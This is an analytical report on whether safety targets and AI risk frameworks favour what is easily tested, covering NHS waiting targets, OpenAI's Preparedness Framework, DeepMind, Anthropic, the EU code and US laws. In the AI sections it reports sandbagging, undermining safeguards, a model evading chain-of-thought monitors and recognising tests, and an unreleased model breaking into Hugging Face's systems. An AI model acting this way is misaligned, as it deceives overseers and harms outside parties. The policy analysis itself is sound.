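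Explosions are so rare that it is hard to tell whether the new indicators have prevented any. Suppose one refinery would suffer a catastrophe once in a hundred years on average and another once in ten. The safer refinery has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a decade without one, and the more dangerous refinery has about a 37 per cent chance, so an inspector who sees a clean decade learns little about which refinery it is. Leaks happen more often, so a fall in leaks across the whole industry would be informative, but only if smaller leaks have the same causes as explosions, an assumption BP's managers had made about injuries.

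The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) describes the steps the industry has taken since the explosion. It also mentions a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, that killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Ohio in 2022. Neither one more accident nor a decade without any would be enough to show whether the indicators worked.

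Testing an AI model for dangerous biological capabilities is a better safety measure than BP's injury rate because it examines the feared hazard directly, like measuring the thickness of a pipe. An AI company would still repeat BP's mistake if it took a reassuring result on this test as a sign that its model was safe in general. A regulator would make the same mistake if it chose which companies to inspect by their scores on this test alone.

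### Waiting times in English hospitals

Hospital care from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is free to patients, but they may wait a long time for non-emergency treatment. In 2000, the government set a maximum wait for admission to every English hospital. The limit was 18 months by March 2001 and fell in steps to six months by December 2005. Under this policy, which critics called "targets and terror", officials checked progress monthly and published the results. They could dismiss the managers of hospitals that missed the target, and they gave successful managers more freedom in running theirs.

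Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, argue that governing by targets rests on two doubtful assumptions: that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole, and that gaming does not matter. Bristol Eye Hospital is evidence against the first, because it met its target for new outpatients partly by cancelling or delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its clinical director told a parliamentary committee that 25 patients had lost sight over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Some ambulance services gamed their target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their records to bring slower responses under the limit.

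These examples show that targets can seriously harm care that no target covers, but not how common such harm was across roughly two hundred hospitals or whether it outweighed the benefit of shorter waits. To answer those questions, researchers needed to know what would have happened without the policy.

Scotland offered a way to estimate how the English policy affected hospital waits. The UK government set health policy for both countries until 1999, when Scotland took charge of its own health service and chose not to copy the English regime. Scotland kept a maximum wait, which was at first shorter than England's, but unlike England it did not publish individual hospitals' results or dismiss managers over them. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared the change in England with the change in Scotland over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences.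 If waits had fallen equally in both countries, the estimated effect of the English policy would have been zero. The data run from April 1997 to March 2004 and exclude the year of transition.

Average waits fell by 13 days more in England than in Scotland. The gain went mostly to patients who would have waited longest. At the 90th percentile, the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded, the fall was 55 days. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer. Propper and colleagues timed each wait from the decision to admit until admission, so a hospital could not shorten it by leaving days out of its official figures.

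They then checked for side effects, such as hospitals treating fewer emergencies or sending patients home too soon. Neither emergency admissions nor the average length of stay changed relative to Scotland. Non-emergency admissions rose by 11 per cent, so hospitals had not shortened their lists by treating fewer people. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of 1.7 per cent. Among heart attack patients, it fell by 2.1 points, from an average of 15.8 per cent. For emergency patients as a whole, there was no clear change.

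Doctors had feared that hospitals would treat routine patients close to the waiting-time limit ahead of patients in greater need. The share of urgent cases that hospitals admitted within two weeks did fall in England relative to Scotland, by about 2 per cent, but the two countries had already begun to diverge before the policy, so the comparison could not show whether the policy caused the fall.

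Anything else that changed in England after 1999 could have produced the same differences between the two countries, so Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals with one another. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the waiting limit unless treated within the next three months. For each additional percentage point of pressure, a hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter. Death rates and the share of patients with complications were no higher where the pressure was greater, and urgent patients were just as likely to be admitted within two weeks.

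The same comparison showed some manipulation. Each point of pressure also led a hospital to remove 14 more patients from its list and to suspend 8 more. Suspended patients, whom the hospital had classed as unfit or unavailable for treatment, did not count towards the target. For every ten additional admissions, hospitals took five or six people off the list by other means. Propper and colleagues conclude that this was either better upkeep of the lists or too limited to affect patients' health overall. But they acknowledge that their measures of quality are crude and cover only people whom a hospital treated. Some of those taken off the list may never have received hospital treatment.

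That gap is serious. A death rate does not include a patient who goes blind because an eye clinic cancelled an appointment, and it usually does not include one who spends another year in pain. The study makes it unlikely that the targets led to many more deaths among hospital patients, but it cannot rule out a good deal of harm of the kind seen in Bristol.

Patients could also wait longer before their official wait began. In a 2014 study of joint replacement, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014), Marques and colleagues found that official waits fell drastically between 2006 and 2009, but the total time patients spent waiting for hospital care did not. Patients with short official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before they joined the list. The study covered one kind of operation, in later years than Propper and colleagues studied, so it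 does not overturn their result, but it suggests that some of the improvement in later figures came from starting the count later.

*Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compares England with Wales, which also had targets and had similar hospitals and resources. The main difference after 2001 was what happened to hospitals that failed. The English regime again produced shorter waits, which suggests that the sanctions caused much of the reduction. One of the three economists, Gwyn Bevan, was also Hood's co-author on the criticism of gaming. The two findings are compatible, because a target can shorten most people's waits and still lead some managers to cheat.

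### When did other work suffer?

One difference between the hospitals and the schools was spare capacity. English hospitals received more money during these years and met the targets largely by treating more people. Propper and colleagues found the same fall in waiting times after allowing for spending and staffing, but they think generous budgets probably made it easier to reorganise services. A school day is harder to lengthen. Even so, nearly three in ten of the districts that gave more time to English or mathematics did so without cutting any other subject or break covered by the survey. Displacement seems to have depended on whether the extra effort had to come out of a fixed total.

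It may also have helped that the government announced the limits years in advance and tightened them in steps. Managers gained little by rushing through only the patients closest to this year's limit if next year's would cover the rest. Most people in the NHS also already wanted to reduce long waits, and Propper and colleagues suggest that staff worked harder for that reason. Neither explanation has been tested separately. Researchers at an AI company might likewise support a requirement to test whether their models can help with biological weapons, but they may be less willing to work extra hours on a test that they think misses the danger.

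It also mattered whether anyone measured the work that had no target. Death rates carried no penalty under the waiting-time policy, but hospitals recorded them and regulators already used them to judge quality, so a manager who let patients die to shorten a queue would have run a serious risk of discovery. Nobody kept a comparable national count of delayed eye appointments. At Texas City, BP could have found the overdue equipment tests, but they did not enter the injury rate by which it judged safety. The care that survived best in England had no target but was still measured, so the result gives defenders of targets only limited support. It shows that a strict target need not harm other work that somebody counts, but many of the AI risks that critics worry about are not counted at all.

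Catastrophic risks from AI are also closer to Texas City in how long neglect can go unnoticed. English hospitals admitted more than four million emergency patients in 2003–04, so even a small rise in the death rate would have shown up within months, and the government could have changed its policy. An AI company that neglects a catastrophic danger may go years without an accident, as a badly maintained refinery can. Until an accident happened, its record would look the same as a careful company's, and a study like the one comparing England and Scotland would find no difference between them.

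## Which risks do AI laws and company policies require to be tested?

Companies and legislators can learn little about catastrophic risks from past accidents, so they depend on what developers check beforehand. Critics claim that the strictest duties apply to risks for which model-level tests exist. This is mostly true of the leading AI companies' policies but less true of the laws. European rules require tests for four risks whether or not good tests exist, while the American laws name certain harms and let each developer choose how to assess them.

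### How OpenAI decides what to track

OpenAI makes the link between tests and duties explicit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy that the company first published in December 2023, reserves its strictest treatment for "Tracked Categories" of capability. A capability belongs there if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which draw in part on a similar policy from Meta:

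1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can construct or adopt capability evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools available in 2021.
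5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible could prevent it once the process had begun.

A risk can meet the second criterion before anyone has written a test for it, but only tests of what a model can do count. Evidence about a model's propensities (what it tends to do when free to choose) or its effects on people after release would not make a risk measurable in this sense. The test must also closely track the potential for harm, which should exclude a convenient quiz with little bearing on the danger. However, no AI model has yet caused most of these harms, so OpenAI's staff have to judge for themselves how closely a test tracks them.

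OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for the capabilities it tracks. A model with "High" capability would make an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability would open a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. The framework directs OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model.

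OpenAI's duties are much lighter for a "Research Category", the framework's name for a capability that could contribute to severe harm but does not meet all five criteria. The company commits to study how the harm might occur, work on tests and publish summaries of its findings where feasible.

### What OpenAI took off the list

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four areas of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 2 tracks three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI gave a different reason for each change.

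AI self-improvement means the ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable. OpenAI used to treat it as part of model autonomy, but separated it because it posed a distinct risk that was plausible, new and potentially irremediable, and because it needed different tests from the rest of that category. One sign of Critical capability is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This measures the speed of the company's research, so assessing even a tracked risk need not depend entirely on tests of the model.

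Two other parts of model autonomy became research categories. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources. OpenAI said its threat models, or accounts of how these abilities would lead to harm, were not mature enough. This is indirectly a measurement problem, because nobody can tell whether a test tracks a harm without some account of how the harm would happen.

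Nuclear and radiological weapons also became a research category. OpenAI pointed out that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which suggests that a model's help would add little to the danger. It also said that much of the necessary knowledge is secret, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. This second reason is the closest OpenAI comes to the drunkard's search, because it concerns how hard the risk is to study rather than how large it is.

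Two more research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, concern the tests and protections. Sandbagging means performing differently in a test than under real conditions, for example by deliberately doing badly. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving the people in charge of a model or sabotaging the code that restrains it. OpenAI did not explain individually why it made these two research categories, but said in general that some research categories cause no direct harm and could still weaken the protections against tracked risks.

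OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely. It said that many persuasion risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and did not fit the framework's criteria, in particular its definition of severe harm. OpenAI had scored earlier models on persuasion, and it did not say that testing for it was impossible. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, OpenAI instead assigns persuasion to restrictions on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

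OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should help users make their own decisions, though OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. A model that manipulated people would therefore break the company's guidelines, but no level of persuasive ability would stop its release the way a High score in biology can.

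The framework lists a potential response for each of the five research categories, but two of these responses apply only if a model has High or Critical capability in a tracked category. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI must then report on its safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developer's wishes. For undermining safeguards, it must show that its safeguards would withstand any ability or tendency to undermine them that its staff had discovered. A model that was good at deceiving its overseers but had no High capability in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement would trigger neither requirement. In these two cases, a model's score on one risk determines whether a requirement for another applies, which supports the critics' premise more strongly than the lists do. The other three responses do not depend on a tracked risk. If a model may be sandbagging,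 for example, OpenAI would either find a way of testing that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

### How much depends on the score

OpenAI runs automated tests before each release that the framework covers. For each test, its staff have chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision about safeguards and release.

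Test scores are less decisive at OpenAI than at the hypothetical company that restricted any model with 80 correct answers on its virus test. OpenAI's committee uses "holistic judgment", which includes considering how sound the tests are. It may also recommend no further action if a model stays below the chosen scores. The committee can overrule a misleading biology score because biology is one of the categories OpenAI tracks. It would judge another risk this way only if OpenAI added that risk to the tracked categories, which the company reviews periodically or when it learns something significant.

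OpenAI used this judgement cautiously in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, based on test results and expert assessments. After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

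OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the first of these findings led the company to impose its strictest security on all work with Astra and to begin monitoring every use of the model with tools. A significant amount of research stopped until it could meet the new standard. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20 per cent.

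OpenAI also took on duties that did not depend on a threshold. In July, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which now covers all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) for any model at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. OpenAI took on these duties because of an accident, as no test score had triggered them, and it could learn from the accident only because the break-in was visible and survivable.

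OpenAI sets a test and a threshold for each tracked risk, but even its strictest duties leave it much discretion over what to do when a model reaches the threshold. A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis posted soon after version 2 appeared, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

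### Has OpenAI replaced the framework?

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In its own post that day, OpenAI said more vaguely that it would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that extended beyond it.

OpenAI had apparently not published a new version by mid-November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report dated 17 November, still groups capability tests under the same three tracked categories. According to the results quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public to reach High in self-improvement. The measurability criterion therefore remains in place,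 at least formally.

The same report includes tests for dangers that OpenAI does not track. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering. These results are relevant to sandbagging and undermining safeguards. OpenAI can evidently measure something about both, but neither has its own threshold. The framework applies its strictest duties only to dangers that have a test, but not to every danger that has one.

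OpenAI's practice now also goes beyond its written list of tracked categories. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the GPT-6.2 report, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before its release to customers. The company has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. Reviewers consider whether the protections are together sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. Tests supply much of the evidence, but the judgment can't be reduced to a single score. The reviews directly address the risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes, which the tracked categories cover mostly through other risks.

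InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, describes a plan by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Whenever a model was about to pass a limit, the company would have to prove it had adequate safeguards. The limits would depend mostly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other evaluations. At the first limit, the company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor how the model works.

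Unlike a list of tracked risks, a limit on general ability could apply before anyone had thought of the specific danger. But perplexity is much less directly related to actual harm than a test of virus-growing knowledge is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories would struggle to compare their values and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

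### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its safety policy five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The company builds its Frontier Safety Framework around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a level for models that could be misused to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Flynn, King and Dragan said the new level built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. The framework also has levels for weapons of mass harm, cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research.

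Two companies with similar models therefore reached opposite decisions about similar risks within the same year. They defined the risks somewhat differently, and DeepMind's level requires harm on a severe scale, which OpenAI thought persuasion did not reach. Still, whether a company tests for a risk seems to depend partly on what it has chosen to research and how it defines the category.

DeepMind combines scores with judgement much as OpenAI does. It runs early-warning tests, then makes a broader assessment that ends with an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. When a model reaches a relevant capability level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. For the most advanced research abilities, it also reviews one before using the model widely inside the company. Version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas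 so that staff can notice less extreme risks sooner. Under both companies' policies, crossing a capability level triggers the most demanding review.

Anthropic relies more heavily on written argument. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, sets thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons and for automated research. But the company presents its overall case in periodic Risk Reports, which draw on many kinds of evidence. One threshold concerns a model's opportunity to commit high-stakes sabotage. This depends partly on how much people rely on the model and what they allow it to access, which a test of the model alone could not establish.

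A company can also test for a risk without attaching duties to the results. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic ran many tests of its models' hacking skills, but its policy at the time set no formal threshold for cyberattacks and committed the company only to investigate further.

### Four risks in the European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them. Signatories must assess four specified risks for every such model:

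- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation, such as a coordinated campaign to distort an election

For each of these, signatories must evaluate the model and define measurable tiers of risk based on its capabilities. In Europe, as at OpenAI, the strictest duties therefore go together with model-level tests. But OpenAI considers whether it can measure a risk before deciding to track it, while under the code the risk is already specified and the company must find a way to measure it. A signatory cannot drop manipulation from its assessment just because the tests are poor.

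The code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its examples include damage to the environment and to public mental health, and the concentration of power. A company must assess any of these risks that it decides is systemic for its model. If measurable tiers would be unsuitable for that risk, the company may use other criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable, but it may not do this for the four specified risks.

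This lets the rules cover risks that have no usable score, which critics of AI regulation sometimes overlook. But it depends on the company to raise them. A signatory must always assess the risk of cyberattacks, but it has to assess the concentration of power only if it identifies this as a systemic risk of its own product.

### The American laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

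- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or committed an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Manipulation is not on this list, and neither are harms that build up over many incidents. The law also treats cyberattacks more narrowly than the company policies do. Its clause covers attacks that a model conducts without meaningful oversight, but not those in which a criminal directs the model through each step. Developers have many tests of whether a model can help people hack, so this exclusion does not fit the charge that duties simply follow the available tests.

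The law does not prescribe a test for any of the three. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new model. These duties are the same for a weapons risk with dozens of tests as for loss of control, where the tests are much less developed. The threshold requirement may still favour the better-tested risks in practice, since a company can write a detailed threshold for biology much more easily than for loss of control.

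New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now largely follows California's list of harms. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered harms involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, and barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. This ban, the bill's strongest duty, depended on a judgement about risk and would have applied whether or not the developer had a test for the danger. The final act dropped the ban and relies, like California's law, on published frameworks and incident reports.

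### How the law brought manipulation back

OpenAI (2026) published a second policy document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to meet these legal requirements. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new document serves as OpenAI's published framework under California's law and as the public summary of the fuller one that the EU code requires. Its threshold for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, compared with thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework.

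The document covers the EU code's four risks. One of them is manipulation, which OpenAI defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. Persuasion did not meet the company's own criteria in April 2025, but thirteen months later a closely related risk was back in its policies because the EU code required it.

OpenAI reintroduced manipulation as a risk without specifying a test for it. It describes three tiers of increasing capability, with examples of each, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that measures such as monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing a model beforehand. This is partly reasonable, because an influence campaign depends on accounts and audiences that a laboratory test does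 not have. But monitoring begins only once people are using the model, so it cannot show before release that the model is too dangerous.

The EU code requires measurable tiers for manipulation. OpenAI's document has none, which looks like a gap in compliance, but the document is only a public summary, and the version OpenAI gives to European regulators may contain more. Either way, including manipulation in the code did not quickly lead to a public measure of that risk.

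Loss of control is an intermediate case. OpenAI defines three tiers for it, based on how well a model works on its own and how well it can deceive. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI warns that these tiers are exploratory too, apart from the parts about self-improvement. The document names nuclear weapons, but its weapons tiers describe only biological and chemical threats.

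The table below compares these documents. "Tested" means the document requires or describes tests or capability levels for the risk. "Named" means it mentions the risk without giving it a test or threshold of its own.

| Risk | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | EU code | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
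| Biological and chemical weapons | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named | Named | Tested | Tested | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Named, if without human oversight |
| AI self-improvement | Tested | Tested, under loss of control | Tested | Tested, under loss of control | Absent |
| Other loss of control | Named | Tested, with exploratory tiers | Tested, mainly through AI research levels | Tested | Named |
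| Manipulation | Absent | Named | Tested | Tested | Absent |
| Gradual social harms, such as concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent |

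## Were these risks chosen because they can be tested?

The same risks can have both tests and duties for several reasons. Rule-makers may have chosen them because they could be tested for, or because they were the most severe, within a developer's control, already a concern for national security agencies, or convenient for AI companies. Biological weapons fit most of these descriptions, so they don't help much in deciding which reason is right. Risks that have good tests but few duties, or duties but poor tests, are more informative.

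### OpenAI's stated reasons

The best evidence that risks were chosen because they can be tested comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company tracks a risk only if it is measurable and meets four other criteria. However, OpenAI published these criteria in April 2025 and had been tracking cyberattacks and biological weapons since December 2023. The written criteria cannot explain that earlier choice, although OpenAI's staff may already have had similar criteria in mind.

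OpenAI's removals are stronger evidence. It demoted long-range autonomy and self-replication because its account of how they would lead to harm was not mature enough, without claiming that the harm would be small. Its decision on nuclear weapons is harder to interpret because OpenAI cited both secrecy and the need for fissile material, and the need for fissile material might have been reason enough on its own.

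### Risks with many tests and few duties

If being testable were enough to make a risk subject to strict duties, the risks with the most tests should have the strictest duties. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counted what popular benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models) test. The study combined five benchmarks that large developers cite in their public documents with a newer exam written by experts, for a total of 194,955 questions. A language model then labelled each question with the abilities and tendencies that the EU code tells companies to consider. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

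| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Cyberattack skills | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research | 0 |

Companies and legislators have imposed duties in nearly the reverse order. OpenAI has no threshold for hallucination or bias, and the EU code treats them as tendencies that may contribute to a systemic risk, not as any of its four specified risks.

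Prandi and colleagues also grouped the questions under those four risks. By their count, 88 per cent relate to manipulation, 1.7 per cent to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8 per cent to cyberattacks and 0.4 per cent to loss of control. The figure for manipulation is misleading because it includes all the questions about hallucination and bias. Only about a third of one per cent of the questions test manipulation directly.

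The large counts also make hallucination and bias look better understood than they are. Most of the hallucination questions come from a general-knowledge exam, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. A single benchmark supplies 96 per cent of the bias questions.

The count leaves out the specialised tests on which companies base their strictest duties. Prandi and colleagues' survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic use biosecurity tests from SecureBio, but these are not among the 194,955 questions. The study therefore doesn't show that developers fail to test for weapons, though it does suggest that anyone worried about weapons had to write new tests, because the standard ones contained almost nothing on the subject. Concern about this risk may well have come before the tests, rather than arising because tests were already available.

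Benchmark designers do seem to prefer what is easy to measure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 170 test for known risks that their designers defined in advance, and 33 search for new forms of risks that researchers had already anticipated. Only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Yu and colleagues describe the usual prompts as "optimized for ease of measurement". Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm, so severity can hardly have guided most of the designs. But benchmark designers generally don't decide which risks get legal duties, and legislators have not shared their focus on hallucination and bias.

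Environmental impact is a clearer test of whether measurement is enough, because a company can read its electricity use from a meter. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored how well each covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

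The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of environmental impact and bias was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously, but only the developers could give authoritative figures for their own infrastructure, costs and moderation workforce. Developers interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell a product or comply with a rule. Companies thus neglect some things they could measure quite easily. The study cannot show whether they report tests for weapons risks more thoroughly, because it covered only seven subjects and biosecurity was not one of them.

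### What government documents cover

Governments may choose risks differently from companies. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, some from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, used language models to classify more than 950 AI governance documents. The documents came from AGORA, a collection maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the team extended the work to more than 1,000 documents in April 2026.

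According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the risks covered by the most documents were AI system security, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy, and lack of transparency. The fewest documents covered AI system welfare, risks from many AI systems interacting, economic and cultural devaluation, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm.

Testability explains part of this pattern. Developers can test a system's security and robustness, but not its effect on the distribution of power. Testability doesn't explain why so few documents cover environmental harm, which is measurable, or why so many cover transparency, which depends mostly on what a company discloses. The researchers suggest that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is in policy debate, how directly it fits established regulatory concepts, and whether technical or legal frameworks already exist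 for it. Privacy and security laws, for example, existed long before tests for language models.

The mapping is only a rough guide. Most of the documents are American, federal and in English, and many are proposals that never became law. The language models also tended to label a document as covering governance problems if the text used governance vocabulary, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns readers not to rely on the high ranking of governance failure. The number of documents is also weak evidence of how strict their duties are, and the criticism of AI regulation is about the strictest duties.

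Other governments list different risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a Chinese classification that includes "cognitive" and "ethical" risks from the use of AI as well as risks in cyberspace and the physical world. Researchers in China and Europe can use much the same tests, so something other than testability must explain the difference. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because a government can classify a risk without requiring anyone to test for it.

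### Two meanings of "measurable"

Persuasion is the hardest case to explain if these risks were chosen because they can be tested. Researchers can measure it in a randomised trial by randomly assigning people to talk with either a model or a person, then comparing how much each group's beliefs or behaviour change. Hackenburg and colleagues used randomised trials to measure AI persuasion in June 2026. Their results came too late to influence OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion, but OpenAI already had its own persuasion scores.

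A trial of this kind can measure how many people changed their minds after a conversation, but not how much damage a manipulated election would do. Persuasion rarely directly causes the deaths, grave injuries or financial losses that OpenAI counts as severe harm, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for the removal.

"Measurable" can therefore mean either that a developer can test what a model is able to do or that someone can count the resulting harm. Critics of AI regulation usually mean the first. With persuasion, the ability was measurable but the harm was hard to count. Choosing risks by whether their harm can be counted is still a form of the streetlight effect.

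### Maynard's orphan risks

Andrew Maynard, a risk researcher, describes persuasion as an "orphan risk" in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a paper he published in his newsletter, Future of Being Human, in July 2026. He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published since 2023. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it.

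Manipulation falls into this gap at OpenAI, since the company returned it to its policies only to satisfy the law. Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation had become more likely in the year after OpenAI dropped persuasion. He thinks the list changed because regulators had begun to influence it.

Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks a company includes in its own framework: measurability, severity, auditability (how easily someone can check the company's work) and competitive cost. He attributes the exclusions to how companies define risk. If a company counts only deaths and financial losses above a certain size, nobody there has to take charge of other harms. He would instead define risk as a threat to value, so that a company could consider damage to something people value, such as their ability to trust what they read, without first converting it into deaths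 or dollars.

A risk without an owner may still receive some attention, as persuasion did under OpenAI's usage rules. But as Maynard points out, OpenAI no longer published a threshold for persuasion or committed in advance to a response, and outsiders could no longer follow how its thinking changed across versions of a public document.

Maynard's comparison shows that a company's list of risks depends on who decides what belongs on it. It is less useful for telling which of his four filters matters most, because biological weapons probably pass all of them and gradual social harms may fail all of them. Google DeepMind set a capability level for manipulation, which also shows that a company can keep that risk on its list when no law requires it to.

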